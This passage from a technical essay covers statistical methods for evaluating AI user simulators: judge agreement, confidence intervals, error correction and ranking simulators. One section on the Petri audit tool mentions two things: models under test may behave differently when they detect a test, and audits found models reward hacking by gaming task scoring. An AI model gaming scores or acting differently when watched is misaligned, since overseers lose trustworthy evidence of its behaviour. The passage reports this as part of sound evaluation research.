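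The judge was also far larger, with 397 billion parameters instead of 9 billion, and its instructions included some knowledge of how people behave, for instance that it shouldn't penalise a message just for changing the subject. The task was easier too, because the simulator wrote one message at a time in a real conversation and never had to simulate a whole one.

Wang and colleagues checked the result with a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and with 360 people recruited online. Each person read a user's earlier conversations and then chose which of two messages that user had written. This table shows how often people chose the simulated message:

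| Simulator | Chat | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 49% | 41% |
| Also rewarded for matching the content of the real message | 50% | 52% |
| Also rewarded by the Turing judge | 57% | 50% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. On Reddit, the Turing reward clearly helped, raising the simulator from 41% to the ideal 50%, but the content reward did about as well.

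The chat result is harder to interpret. If the aim is to be indistinguishable from the user, the best score is 50%, which the other two simulators had already reached, but Wang and colleagues treat 57% as the best in the column. People preferred the trained simulator's messages to the real ones, which suggests that it had learned what a typical message is supposed to look like. The reward encourages this even with the cap, because it is higher for a score of 5 than for a 4, the middle of the scale.

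Asking raters whether a person could have written a message tests whether it is plausible, not whether it is typical. A simulator can pass every time without ever doing the odd things real users do, such as changing the subject, ignoring a good answer or asking about something the assistant has just explained. In another test, Sonnet 4.6 scored how closely each chat message engaged with the conversation and fitted the user's past behaviour, and the real messages scored lower than the trained simulator's. An evaluator who used that score to measure realism would rate the simulator as more realistic than the real users.

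The human results may also overstate how natural all three simulators are. Even without the Turing reward, people couldn't distinguish the fine-tuned simulator's chat messages from real ones. Sonnet 4.6 was generally better than the human majority at finding the real message, except with the Turing-trained simulator in chat, where they were about equal. So a good model judge can be better at this than ordinary paid raters, and a 50% score from such raters is weak evidence that a simulator is natural.

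This is consistent with Gul and colleagues' results, and it shows that a pair judge can be a useful reward if it is strong, is given the user's history and is limited in what it can reward. Nobody seems to have shown that the same design works for whole conversations in which the simulator also has a goal. Wang and colleagues tried their chat simulator on task-oriented conversations, where the judge's average score rose from 3.27 to 3.86 out of 7, but they didn't measure whether the simulated users achieved their goals.

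### What a kappa of 0.72 covers

*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement between a model judge and people. The simulated customers receive sales calls in Chinese about financial products. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how colloquial each reply was from 1 to 5. People checked 500 samples for each of the study's metrics, and their judgments agreed with the automated judge's with a kappa of at least 0.72.

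That is a good result, and much higher than the 0.022 that Ai and Litman found, but the two tasks were different. Ai and Litman's judges had to decide whether a student was real. Here the raters scored replies against written criteria, which describe natural speech as having fillers, pauses, repetition and self-correction. People and a model can agree on those scores without either being able to recognise a real customer. If every simulated reply began with "um", both might give every reply full marks and so agree closely, although no group of real customers talks like that.

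The final simulator scored 4.97 out of 5, compared with 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.21 for GPT-5 with a prompt. The published comparison has no score for real customers, so readers can't tell whether 4.97 is right or too high. If real customers average 4.5, the version before reinforcement learning was more realistic.

The training reward included the judge's criteria for colloquial speech, so a higher score was to be expected. Li and colleagues also report perplexity, which doesn't depend on the judge and measures how badly a model predicts what real customers said. During reinforcement learning, the judge's score rose by half a point, but perplexity barely changed, from 17.52 to 17.49 (lower is better). Li and colleagues argue, fairly, that perplexity misses qualities such as consistency over a long call. But it should at least partly reflect colloquial wording, and by that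 measure the simulator got barely any closer to real customers.

To use the judge as a test of naturalness, Li and colleagues would need to mix real calls into the sample without telling the judge or the human raters which calls were real. They already have more than 70,000 real calls, so adding some would take little extra work.

### How Petri scores realism

Anthropic looks for bad behaviour in its Claude models with Petri, an audit tool it has used in the alignment assessment of every model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model, the auditor, holds simulated conversations with the model under test, and a model judge then scores the transcripts. If a conversation looks artificial, the model under test may realise that it is being tested and behave differently.

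For that reason Anthropic added what it calls a realism classifier, a prompted model judge rather than a trained discriminator, which checks the auditor's behaviour at each turn. According to the documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the realism filter is off by default and, when switched on, has a default minimum score of 0.6. To know how strict that threshold is, an evaluator would need to see how many real users' messages pass it.

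*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a second measure, the "realism win rate", for how distinguishable Petri's transcripts are from real use. In audits for reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly, the average win rate was 4.6%. Giving the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments raised it to 32.8%. If the rate works like other win rates, audits that nobody could distinguish from real use would score 50%, so even the improved audits were still fairly easy to spot.

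The more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often the models cheated. So a low realism score doesn't prove that an audit's conclusion is wrong, at least for cheating.

The win rate also covers the whole transcript, including the code and tools, which are what Kissane and colleagues improved. So it could rise a great deal without the simulated user sounding any more like a person. To use it on a user simulator, an evaluator would have to compare only the user's messages, as with a discriminator.

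## Estimating a validity rate from a sample

Gul and colleagues measured UserLM-2.0's validity rate of 46.2% under specific conditions. They used 2,000 task intents: 202 with one sub-goal, 336 each with two, three, four and five, 335 with six and 119 with seven. The assistant was Qwen3.5-9B, answering without a reasoning step. The simulated user could send up to six messages, sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Changing the assistant, turn limit or temperature would change the rate being estimated.

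The uncertainty in the rate also depends on which tasks it is meant to cover. An evaluator may want the rate for exactly these 2,000 tasks, in which case the only uncertainty comes from differences in the simulator's behavior between runs. More often, the evaluator wants to know how the simulator would do on new tasks of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The uncertainty then also includes chance variation in which tasks were drawn. The population here is artificial, because Gul and colleagues evened out the number of tasks at most levels of difficulty instead of keeping WildChat's mix.

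### Several conversations on one task

Suppose an evaluator runs the dinner task four times and gets four valid conversations. That is weaker evidence than valid conversations on four different tasks, since an easy task tends to be easy every time. Let $r$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations on the same task, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single outcome. The average of $m$ conversations on one task then has variance

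$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)r\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It equals 1 when $r$ is 0, and every conversation counts in full. It equals $m$ when $r$ is 1, and the extra conversations add no information.

Miller gives a more general formula, which reduces to this one when every group has the same size. One of his examples is MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. The standard error was 1.88 times as large as it would have been for 2,500 unrelated questions. Squaring this gives a design effect of about 3.5, so $r$ was about 0.28.

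Nobody has published $r$ for simulated users, but the results for UserLM-2.0 suggest a minimum. Its validity rate falls from 91% on tasks with one sub-goal to 13% on tasks with seven, and the number of sub-goals alone accounts for about 22% of the variance in outcomes. Since conversations on the same task have the same number of sub-goals, $r$ should be at least 0.2. In an example from Miller, the chance of success is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes $r$ one third. With that value, four conversations per task would have a design effect of 2, so 8,000 conversations would give an estimate only as precise as 4,000 independent ones.

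Gul and colleagues simulated four conversations per task but ran Pangram on only one of them, chosen at random. A conversation that fails both discriminators can't get a naturalness verdict without Pangram, so they probably computed the validity rates from one conversation per task.

The published figures support this inference. Gul and colleagues give five validity rates for a single level of difficulty to one decimal place, and each matches a whole number of tasks:

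| Sub-goals | Simulator | Validity rate | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | UserLM-2.0 | 36.6% | 123 of 336 |
| 5 | Its starting checkpoint | 11.3% | 38 of 336 |
| 6 | UserLM-2.0 | 23.6% | 79 of 335 |
| 7 | UserLM-2.0 | 12.6% | 15 of 119 |
| 7 | Best earlier simulator | 0.8% | 1 of 119 |

If all four conversations counted, the number of valid conversations would have to be a multiple of four in every row, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Gul and colleagues also describe the 46.2% as a share of task intents.

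They report no confidence intervals, but the usual formula gives one. With $n$ independent tasks and an observed rate $\hat p$, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.462\times0.538}{2000}}\approx 2.2\text{ percentage points.}$$

An evaluator who mistook the data for 8,000 independent conversations would calculate a margin of 1.1 points. Four fully tested conversations per task would give a margin of about 1.5 points if $r$ is one third, and no number of repeats could bring it below about 1.3. Adding new tasks therefore reduces the margin more than repeating existing ones.

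The 2.2-point margin could be slightly too large or too small. Fixing the number of tasks at each difficulty removes some of the sampling variation, which would reduce the margin to about 1.9 points. But several tasks may come from the same WildChat user, and one person's requests tend to be alike. This other form of clustering would widen the margin.

### When few conversations pass

The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent outcomes roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that with fewer than a few hundred items, the formula usually makes error bars much too small. The best earlier simulator produced 1 valid conversation in 119, for which the formula gives an interval from −0.8% to 2.5%. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low.

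The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the variance from each candidate for the true rate instead of from the observed one. It includes every rate $\theta$ for which

$$|\hat p-\theta|\le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. Solving for $\theta$ gives the two ends:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

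For UserLM-2.0's 15 valid conversations in 119, the interval is roughly 8% to 20%, and for the earlier simulator it is 0.1% to 4.6%. The intervals don't overlap, so UserLM-2.0 is clearly better on these tasks, but there are too few valid conversations to estimate the ratio between the two rates precisely. If one more of the earlier simulator's conversations had been valid, the ratio would have fallen from 15 to 7.5. A standard approximate interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to over 100.

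Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many kinds of interval on simulated and real evaluation results. For a single pass rate with 15 to 100 items, he recommends Wilson's interval and advises against the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The bootstrap's intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting he tried.

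### Correcting for the test's mistakes

All these intervals assume that the test's verdicts are correct. But a model judge can overlook a sub-goal and pass a faulty conversation. To correct for such errors, an evaluator needs a standard to compare the verdicts against, such as the verdicts of careful readers who apply the same conditions.

Let $\theta$ be the share of conversations that are truly valid by that standard, $s$ the share of valid conversations that pass the test, and $f$ the share of invalid ones that pass. The observed pass rate $p$ contains both kinds of pass:

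$$p=s\theta+f(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is with an imperfect test:

$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose the test passes 90% of valid conversations and 5% of invalid ones. UserLM-2.0's pass rate of 46.2% then gives an estimated validity rate of (0.462 − 0.05)/0.85 = 48.5%, a small change. GPT-5.6-Sol's estimate falls much further in relative terms, from 6.7% to 2.0%, because about 98% of its conversations would be invalid, and the 5% of those that pass would account for 4.9 of the 6.7 points.

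The result for a low rate depends heavily on $f$. This table keeps $s$ at 90%:

| Invalid conversations that pass | UserLM-2.0 (observed 46.2%) | UserLM-8B (observed 13.0%) | GPT-5.6-Sol (observed 6.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.3% | 14.4% | 7.4% |
| 1% | 50.8% | 13.5% | 6.4% |
| 3% | 49.7% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 48.5% | 9.4% | 2.0% |

UserLM-2.0 comes out about 7 times as good as GPT-5.6-Sol in the first row and 24 times as good in the last. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect test makes low rates look too high and high rates look too low. With the error rates assumed here, false positives and false negatives cancel out when a third of the conversations are valid.

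The 5% is an assumption, and it must be too high for some simulators. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another prompted assistant model, passed in 0.3% of its conversations. If 5% of its invalid conversations passed, its observed rate would be about 5% even if it never produced a valid one. So $f$ can't be much above 0.3% for that simulator. $f$ may be higher for GPT-5.6-Sol, whose conversations come closer to passing the naturalness condition.

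### Why real conversations are not enough

Real conversations can help estimate $s$. If an evaluator assumes they are all valid, every failure is a test error. About 20% of them fail, so $s$ would be about 80% instead of 90%. UserLM-2.0's true validity rate could then be as high as 58% if no invalid conversation passed.

They can't be used to estimate $f$, because an evaluator can only count wrongful passes among conversations known to be invalid. The evaluator could make some by deleting the message about the coeliac guest from a valid conversation about dinner, or by pasting in the task intent. But these faults are probably easier to detect than the subtler ones simulators produce, so the estimate of $f$ would be too low. Having people read a random sample of the simulator's own conversations is safer, because the sample contains its actual mistakes in their usual proportions.

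Lee and colleagues assume that human verdicts are correct. This is reasonable for coverage, because a careful reader can check each sub-goal against the text, but much less so for naturalness, because ordinary readers are bad at recognising real users. Correcting the test to match their verdicts would give a statistically precise estimate that reproduced their misconceptions. One solution is to have readers judge only quality and coverage, and use a fixed set of classifiers to judge naturalness. The corrected rate is then the share of conversations that readers accept and that also pass the classifiers.

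### Combining human and automatic labels

An evaluator with 200 human labels and 2,000 automatic ones would waste information by ignoring the automatic labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to use both without assuming anything about how the automatic labels were produced.

Suppose readers label a random 200 of 2,000 conversations and accept 49% of them, while the test passes 47% of the same 200. The test is therefore about two points too strict. On the other 1,800 conversations the test passes 46%, so the corrected estimate is 48%. In general, the estimate is

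$$\hat\theta=\bar y+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}}-\hat p_{\text{labelled}}),$$

where $\bar y$ is the share that the readers accept and the two $\hat p$ are the test's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled conversations. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in this example. With $\lambda=0$, the evaluator would use the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose the weight from the data, so that a poor test gets little influence. The result is then essentially never worse than with human labels alone.

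Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method for yes-or-no labels. Applied to 200 human labels and 1,800 further automatic ones, with the same assumed error rates of the test as before, their formulas give these approximate 95% margins in percentage points:

| Method | True rate 48.5% | True rate 2.0% |
|---|---|---|
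| Human labels alone | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda=1$ | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Prediction-powered, best $\lambda$ | 4.1 | 1.7 |

Every way of using the test improves on the human labels alone for the better simulator. For the weaker one, the Rogan-Gladen correction doubles the margin, because it subtracts an uncertain $f$ from a pass rate barely larger than $f$. The margins in the last column are rough, since 200 conversations would contain only about four valid ones.

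Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, and treated about 10% of the votes in each comparison, only 40 to 50, as the human labels. Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly three times as wide as those from prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight. For some judges, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true result in 1,000 random splits of the data.

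### How many human labels

The benefit depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the human and automatic labels. If $h$ of $N$ conversations have human labels, then each one is worth about

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2(1-h/N)}$$

labels in a study without the test. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, when each human label does the work of about 1.5, and too poor to use below 0.2.

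The same test can fall on either side of Arawjo's first threshold, depending on the share of conversations that are valid. With the error rates assumed above, $\rho^2$ is 0.73 when 48.5% of conversations are valid, and 200 labels combined with the test give the same precision as nearly 580 labels alone. When only 2% are valid, $\rho^2$ falls to 0.23, and the same 200 labels are equivalent to about 250. Most of the passes are then mistakes, so a pass is weak evidence that a reader would judge the conversation valid.

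Without the test, an evaluator would need about 385 human labels to estimate a rate near 50% to within five points. With the test and 2,000 conversations, about 120 labels would be enough if $\rho^2$ were 0.73, and about 250 if it were 0.4. Arawjo's software gives no result with fewer than 15 labels, but 15 is the minimum for the method to work and would leave a very wide interval.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval less than ten points wide, partly because the negative part of the interval is cut off. The observed pass rate in that example equals the share of invalid items that pass, so the corrected rate is zero. If the corrected rate were well above zero, 200 labels would likely produce a wider interval.

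The labelled conversations have to be a random sample. If readers choose the ones that look suspicious, the test's error on those won't match its error on the rest.

### Reusing old labels

Labelling a new sample for every simulator takes a lot of work, which one could avoid by estimating the test's error rates once and reusing them. Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan-Gladen correction partly because it remains unbiased when the share of valid items changes, provided that $s$ and $f$ stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference does not. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also estimates a judge's error rates from labelled data, then uses them in a corrected significance test on a large unlabelled set.

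*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one simulator's error rates for another can give badly wrong results when their error rates differ. Suppose simulator A has a true validity rate of 12% and simulator B has one of 10%. The test passes 90% of valid conversations from both, but 1% of A's invalid conversations and 6% of B's. The observed rates are 11.7% for A and 14.4% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 12% and 15%, so B still wrongly appears better, and a larger sample would only increase the evaluator's confidence in that ranking.

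Fiedler found a reversal like this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. One judge's value of $s-f$ was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Errors in shared rates grow in proportion to $1/(s-f)$, so they are much larger when the judge is weak.

Different simulators fail in different ways. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate of 0.3% suggests that almost none of its failures get past the test, but a simulator trained to satisfy similar judges and discriminators could well produce more wrongful passes. Evaluators should therefore label a random sample from each simulator, unless they have checked that the error rates are similar.

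### Comparing simulators on the same tasks

Two simulators tend to find the same tasks hard. If both attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them task by task, which removes some of the luck of which tasks came up. Let $A$ and $B$ be 1 or 0 for whether each simulator's conversation on a task is valid. The difference between their rates has variance

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{n},$$

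and the covariance is positive when the simulators do well on the same tasks. UserLM-2.0 leads the checkpoint it started from by 18.4 points. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives a margin of 2.9 points. The shared effect of the number of sub-goals reduces this to about 2.5, and other things that make a task hard for both simulators would reduce it further.

Pairing can matter more when the difference is small. Suppose two simulators attempt 100 tasks:

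| | B valid | B invalid |
|---|---|---|
| A valid | 30 | 16 |
| A invalid | 6 | 48 |

Simulator A's validity rate is 46% and simulator B's is 36%. If the evaluator treats the results as unrelated samples, the interval for the difference is about −4 to 24 points, so they can't tell which simulator is better. But the difference comes only from the 22 tasks where just one simulator produced a valid conversation, and that simulator was A in 16 of them.

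For such data, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one task to each kind of disagreement before applying a paired version of the usual formula. The interval here runs from 0.6 to 19 points. He also recommends the McNemar mid-p test, which calculates how often 22 fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven, counting equally uneven splits at half weight. The result is 3.5%, so both methods favour A, though not by much.

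Repeating conversations can also reduce the standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over repeated answers reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2. An evaluator of user simulators would have to run the complete test on every repeat, including any paid AI-text detector.

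Pairing reduces chance variation but doesn't correct a test that favours one of the simulators. Arawjo found that significance tests on uncorrected judge labels produced too many false positives. With yes-or-no labels, closer agreement between the judge and humans reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) combines pairing with human labels. Readers label both systems' outputs on a random sample of tasks, and the evaluator applies the prediction-powered formula to the differences between the systems instead of to each system separately. The paper tests the method on six sets of machine translations. When most items have only automatic scores, the share of human labels the method saves is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic differences.

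That correlation can be low even if the test's verdicts on each simulator closely match the readers' verdicts. For example, the test and the readers may both fail most conversations with seven sub-goals, which raises their agreement but doesn't help decide which simulator handled a particular task better.

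## Comparing simulators by their validity rates

Gul and colleagues compared twelve simulators on the same 2,000 tasks. Six are assistant models prompted to play a user, and the other six are fine-tuned models, including UserLM-2.0 and its starting checkpoint, UserLM-2.0-SFT.

| Simulator | Valid | Lowest published pass rate | Cost per 100 valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompted* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.3% | Naturalness, 2.1% | $1,331.35 |
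| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | Naturalness, 2.6% | $11.98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.6% | Naturalness, 2.8% | $14.79 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3.4% | Naturalness, 4.9% | $20.89 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 4.0% | Naturalness, 4.9% | $63.48 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6.7% | Naturalness, 10.2% | $205.20 |
| *Fine-tuned* | | | |
| HumanLM-Opinion | 0.2% | Naturalness, 1.4% | $125.26 |
| USP | 5.0% | Termination, 42.1% | $0.37 |
| UserLM-8B | 13.0% | Termination, 37.5% | $0.16 |
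| SFTUser-14B | 14.1% | Naturalness, 40.9% | $2.14 |
| UserLM-2.0-SFT | 27.8% | Termination, 62.5% | $0.19 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 46.2% | Naturalness, 71.8% | $0.11 |
| *Real users* | 80.2% | Quality, 87.9% | |

UserLM-2.0's lead is much larger than the sampling error of about two points, but the difference between SFTUser-14B and UserLM-8B is not, so the order of those two could be due to chance.

The third column leaves out coverage because Gul and colleagues published only its average. Naturalness is still certainly the weakest condition for every prompted simulator. A conversation that fails the coverage condition expresses at most three-quarters of its sub-goals, so GPT-5.6-Sol's average coverage of 79.7% means at least 19% of its conversations pass that condition, while only 10.2% pass the naturalness condition.

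The earlier fine-tuned simulators have several weaknesses. USP fails each of the quality, termination and naturalness conditions more than half the time, and its average coverage is only 63.2%, so fixing just one of these problems would not be enough. After training with rewards, UserLM-2.0's weakest condition was naturalness instead of termination, and its naturalness pass rate had hardly changed.

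### The human ceiling

Real users have a validity rate of 80%. About 12% of their conversations fail on quality, and another 8% fail only on coverage. Many of these conversations are probably valid and were failed by mistake.

UserLM-2.0's validity rate is 58% of the human rate of 80.2%. Using 58% as an estimate of the share of its conversations that are truly valid assumes that every real conversation is valid, that the test wrongly rejects valid simulated conversations as often as real ones, and that it never accepts an invalid one.

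The second assumption is doubtful. GPT-5.6-Sol passes the quality condition in 99.3% of its conversations, more often than people do. Dividing its rate by 80.2% would therefore correct for a penalty it hardly ever receives. UserLM-2.0 also passes slightly more often than people. The ceiling also favors real users in one respect, because all their conversations count as properly ended.

On tasks with one sub-goal, UserLM-2.0's validity rate is 91% and that of real users is 88%. The simulator is therefore at 103% of the human rate, so the human rate can't be treated as a maximum. Real users probably score lower because the cleaned data contains only people who sent at least two messages. Someone with a single request who writes twice often repeats it, and about 11% of these real conversations fail on quality.

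Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorBench*, use a better approach for measures that a simulator can overshoot. They compare the vocabulary of simulated and real users by calculating

$$z=\frac{m-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $m$ is the simulated conversation's score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for real users. A simulator that matches the typical person gets zero, and one with an unusually rich vocabulary is as far off as one with an equally poor vocabulary. In the same spirit, a quality pass rate of 99.3% would count as 11 points away from people instead of 11 points better.

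### Easy and hard tasks

UserLM-2.0 is close to real users on simple tasks and far behind them on complicated ones:

| Sub-goals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 88% | 90% | 76% | 68% | 82% | 79% | 82% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 91% | 74% | 50% | 32% | 37% | 24% | 13% |
| UserLM-2.0-SFT | 85% | 58% | 24% | 15% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| SFTUser-14B | 56% | 33% | 9% | 3% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
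| GPT-5.6-Sol | 35% | 11% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| UserLM-2.0 ÷ real users | 103% | 82% | 66% | 47% | 45% | 30% | 15% |

Division is useful in the last row because the coverage threshold is equally strict for both at each length. Dividing removes the odd rise between four and five sub-goals and leaves a steady decline.

The overall rate therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind the test contains. If $w_g$ is the share of tasks with $g$ sub-goals and $V_g$ is the validity rate on them, the overall rate is

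$$V=\sum_g w_g V_g.$$

Gul and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of tasks at most levels. Suppose a developer's users have simpler needs, with 20% of tasks at one sub-goal, 40% at two and 40% at three. UserLM-2.0 would then score

$$0.2\times91+0.4\times74+0.4\times50\approx68\%,$$

and SFTUser-14B would score 28%. Both simulators look much better, and the lead shrinks from 3.3-fold to 2.4-fold. If the tasks were instead split equally between five, six and seven sub-goals, UserLM-2.0 would score only about 24%, but its lead would be more than tenfold.

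None of these figures is correct for every group of users, but a developer can count how often each sub-goal occurs in a sample of their own users' conversations and weight the published rates by those frequencies. This works only if their users otherwise resemble WildChat's.

The mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven prompted simulators on 375 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family. Its User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the simulated user satisfies every applicable criterion (about six per task). The score is like a validity rate without a naturalness condition. Scores range from 60% to 86%.

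Claude Sonnet 4.6 has an average validity rate of 77.8% across the four kinds of business in the test, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4.1-mini. Sonnet leads by at least ten points in airline, retail and banking tasks, but trails in telecom, with 47.4% to GPT-4.1-mini's 73.7%. If half of a developer's tasks were telecom and the rest were split equally among the other three, GPT-4.1-mini would average about 75% and Sonnet about 68%.

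The choice of conditions matters as much. The most common failure in Jain and Sandhu's test was giving information before the assistant had asked for it, which the simulator's instructions prohibited. When they removed the criteria covering this failure, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth to third and Gemma-26B fell from fourth to last. How often a simulator gave information too early was almost unrelated to how often it broke the other rules.

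This is a reason to publish the separate pass rates with any overall rate. In Gul and colleagues' comparison, the naturalness condition affects the overall rate so much that the prompted simulators rank in nearly the same order as they would by naturalness alone. An evaluator who doesn't need natural users would want a ranking without that condition, which Gul and colleagues don't publish.

### A simulator trained for the test

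UserLM-2.0 had an advantage over its competitors because Gul and colleagues trained it on rewards that closely resemble the test. Training and testing used the same model as the quality judge, the same assistant and the same limit of six user messages. The test's discriminators were new, but they had the same design as the training ones and learned from the same collection of conversations. Only the coverage judge and Pangram differed substantially.

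The checkpoint, which was trained without rewards, was already 13.7 points ahead of SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator. Training with rewards added another 18.4 points. So at least two-fifths of UserLM-2.0's lead over SFTUser-14B did not come from rewards that resemble the test.

Some of that first part may come from the training data. The checkpoint was trained on the same cleaned, multi-message WildChat conversations that supplied the discriminators' real examples. SFTUser-14B and UserLM-8B were trained on an earlier and smaller release, and USP on a different collection. A simulator can score lower here because it imitates a different group of real people from the one in the discriminators' examples.

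Similar rewards don't guarantee a high score, though. All six experimental versions that Gul and colleagues trained with other sets of rewards scored lower than the checkpoint.

Some evidence also comes from measures that the rewards did not directly target. Of UserLM-2.0's messages, 4.3% express no sub-goal, compared with 6.9% for real users and 18.6% for the checkpoint. Messages that only repeat earlier sub-goals make up 33.0%, almost the same as the 33.3% for real users. But the checkpoint was already at 31.8%, so most of that realism came from imitating people. Training with the rewards also made the simulator slightly wordier, raising the median from 54 words per sub-goal to 59, compared with 34 for real users.

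HumanLM-Opinion was trained to write as a person with given demographics, values and ways of communicating. Gul and colleagues had none of this information, so they marked those fields as missing and put the task intent under "Interests". The instructions also tell the model to write a comment or reply, not to ask an assistant for help. Its validity rate of 0.2% is therefore weak evidence about how well it does what it was trained to do.

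Two of the prompted competitors also helped run the test. GPT-5.6-Luna judged coverage, while Qwen3.5-9B judged quality and played the assistant. Model judges sometimes favour their own writing, and Jain and Sandhu excluded two models from their ranking because those models had helped produce the criteria. The overlap can't have changed the main result here, because neither model passes the naturalness condition in more than 5% of its conversations. But it could affect close comparisons, such as the one between Luna (3.4%) and Kimi-K2.6 (4.0%).

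### The end marker and the six-message limit

Naous and colleagues found that prompted simulators were bad at stopping where real users had stopped. They measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if a simulator stops at most of the right places and rarely at the wrong ones. Four prompted models scored between 1 and 15 out of 100, and UserLM-8B scored 63.5.

In Gul and colleagues' test, the prompted simulators again do badly on termination. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ends only 21.8% of its conversations within six messages, and GPT-5.6-Sol ends about half. The rates are lower on longer tasks, and GPT-5.6-Sol's falls from 72% with one sub-goal to 30% with seven. UserLM-2.0 had learned to finish within the limit, whereas the prompted simulators were only told to end the conversation when they were done. Some of them might have stopped at the seventh or eighth message.

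But the limit can't explain why they rank so low. A valid conversation must also pass on naturalness, so dropping the termination condition could raise GPT-5.6-Sol's validity rate to at most 10.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to at most 2.1%. Qwen3.5-9B ends 91.1% of its conversations properly, but its validity rate is still only 1.6%.

The earlier fine-tuned simulators may have more to gain. UserLM-8B scored well in Naous and colleagues' test of recognizing where real conversations stopped, but ending its own is evidently a different ability. It ends just 37.5% of its conversations here, a smaller share than five of the six prompted simulators do. If termination didn't count, its validity rate could be as high as 47.6%, its pass rate on quality, although its poor coverage would probably keep it well below that. Evaluators could settle the matter by reporting validity rates for several message limits,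 and once without the termination condition.

### The assistant's share of the score

All twelve simulators talked to the same assistant, Qwen3.5-9B, which makes the comparison even, but another assistant might produce a different ranking. Teja and colleagues, whose simulated travellers did much better when the assistant restated each attempt, tried five assistants that differed only in how they worded their replies. They paired each assistant with Qwen3 235B as the simulator, first using the ordinary prompt and then the prompt that makes the simulator keep notes.

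| What the assistant replies | Success, ordinary prompt | Success, with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Which task succeeded or failed | 62.8% | 96.0% |
| Success or failure | 72.6% | 93.2% |
| Everything tried so far | 82.0% | 90.6% |
| Details of the attempt, plus unrequested alternatives after a failure | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| Details of the attempt | 92.8% | 94.2% |

Changing only the assistant's wording shifted the simulator's success rate by 30 points. Of the workflows that failed with the first assistant, 82.8% succeeded with the last. In one of these workflows, the simulated user had five car models to ask for and gave up after three. When the assistant repeated the name of each model it had tried, the simulator went on to the fourth and got a taxi.

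The notes reduced the standard deviation across the five assistants from 12.4 points to 2.0. The assistant with the worst results without notes had the best results with them. A simulator that keeps its own record relies much less on the assistant to keep track of the conversation.

Notes do not help every model, however. They lowered the success rate of the smallest model, Qwen3 32B, from 25.2% to 16.8%. Reminding the simulator of its goal is not enough either. When Teja and colleagues repeated the whole goal in every prompt, Qwen3 235B's success rate with the second assistant in the table fell from 72.6% to 64.2%.

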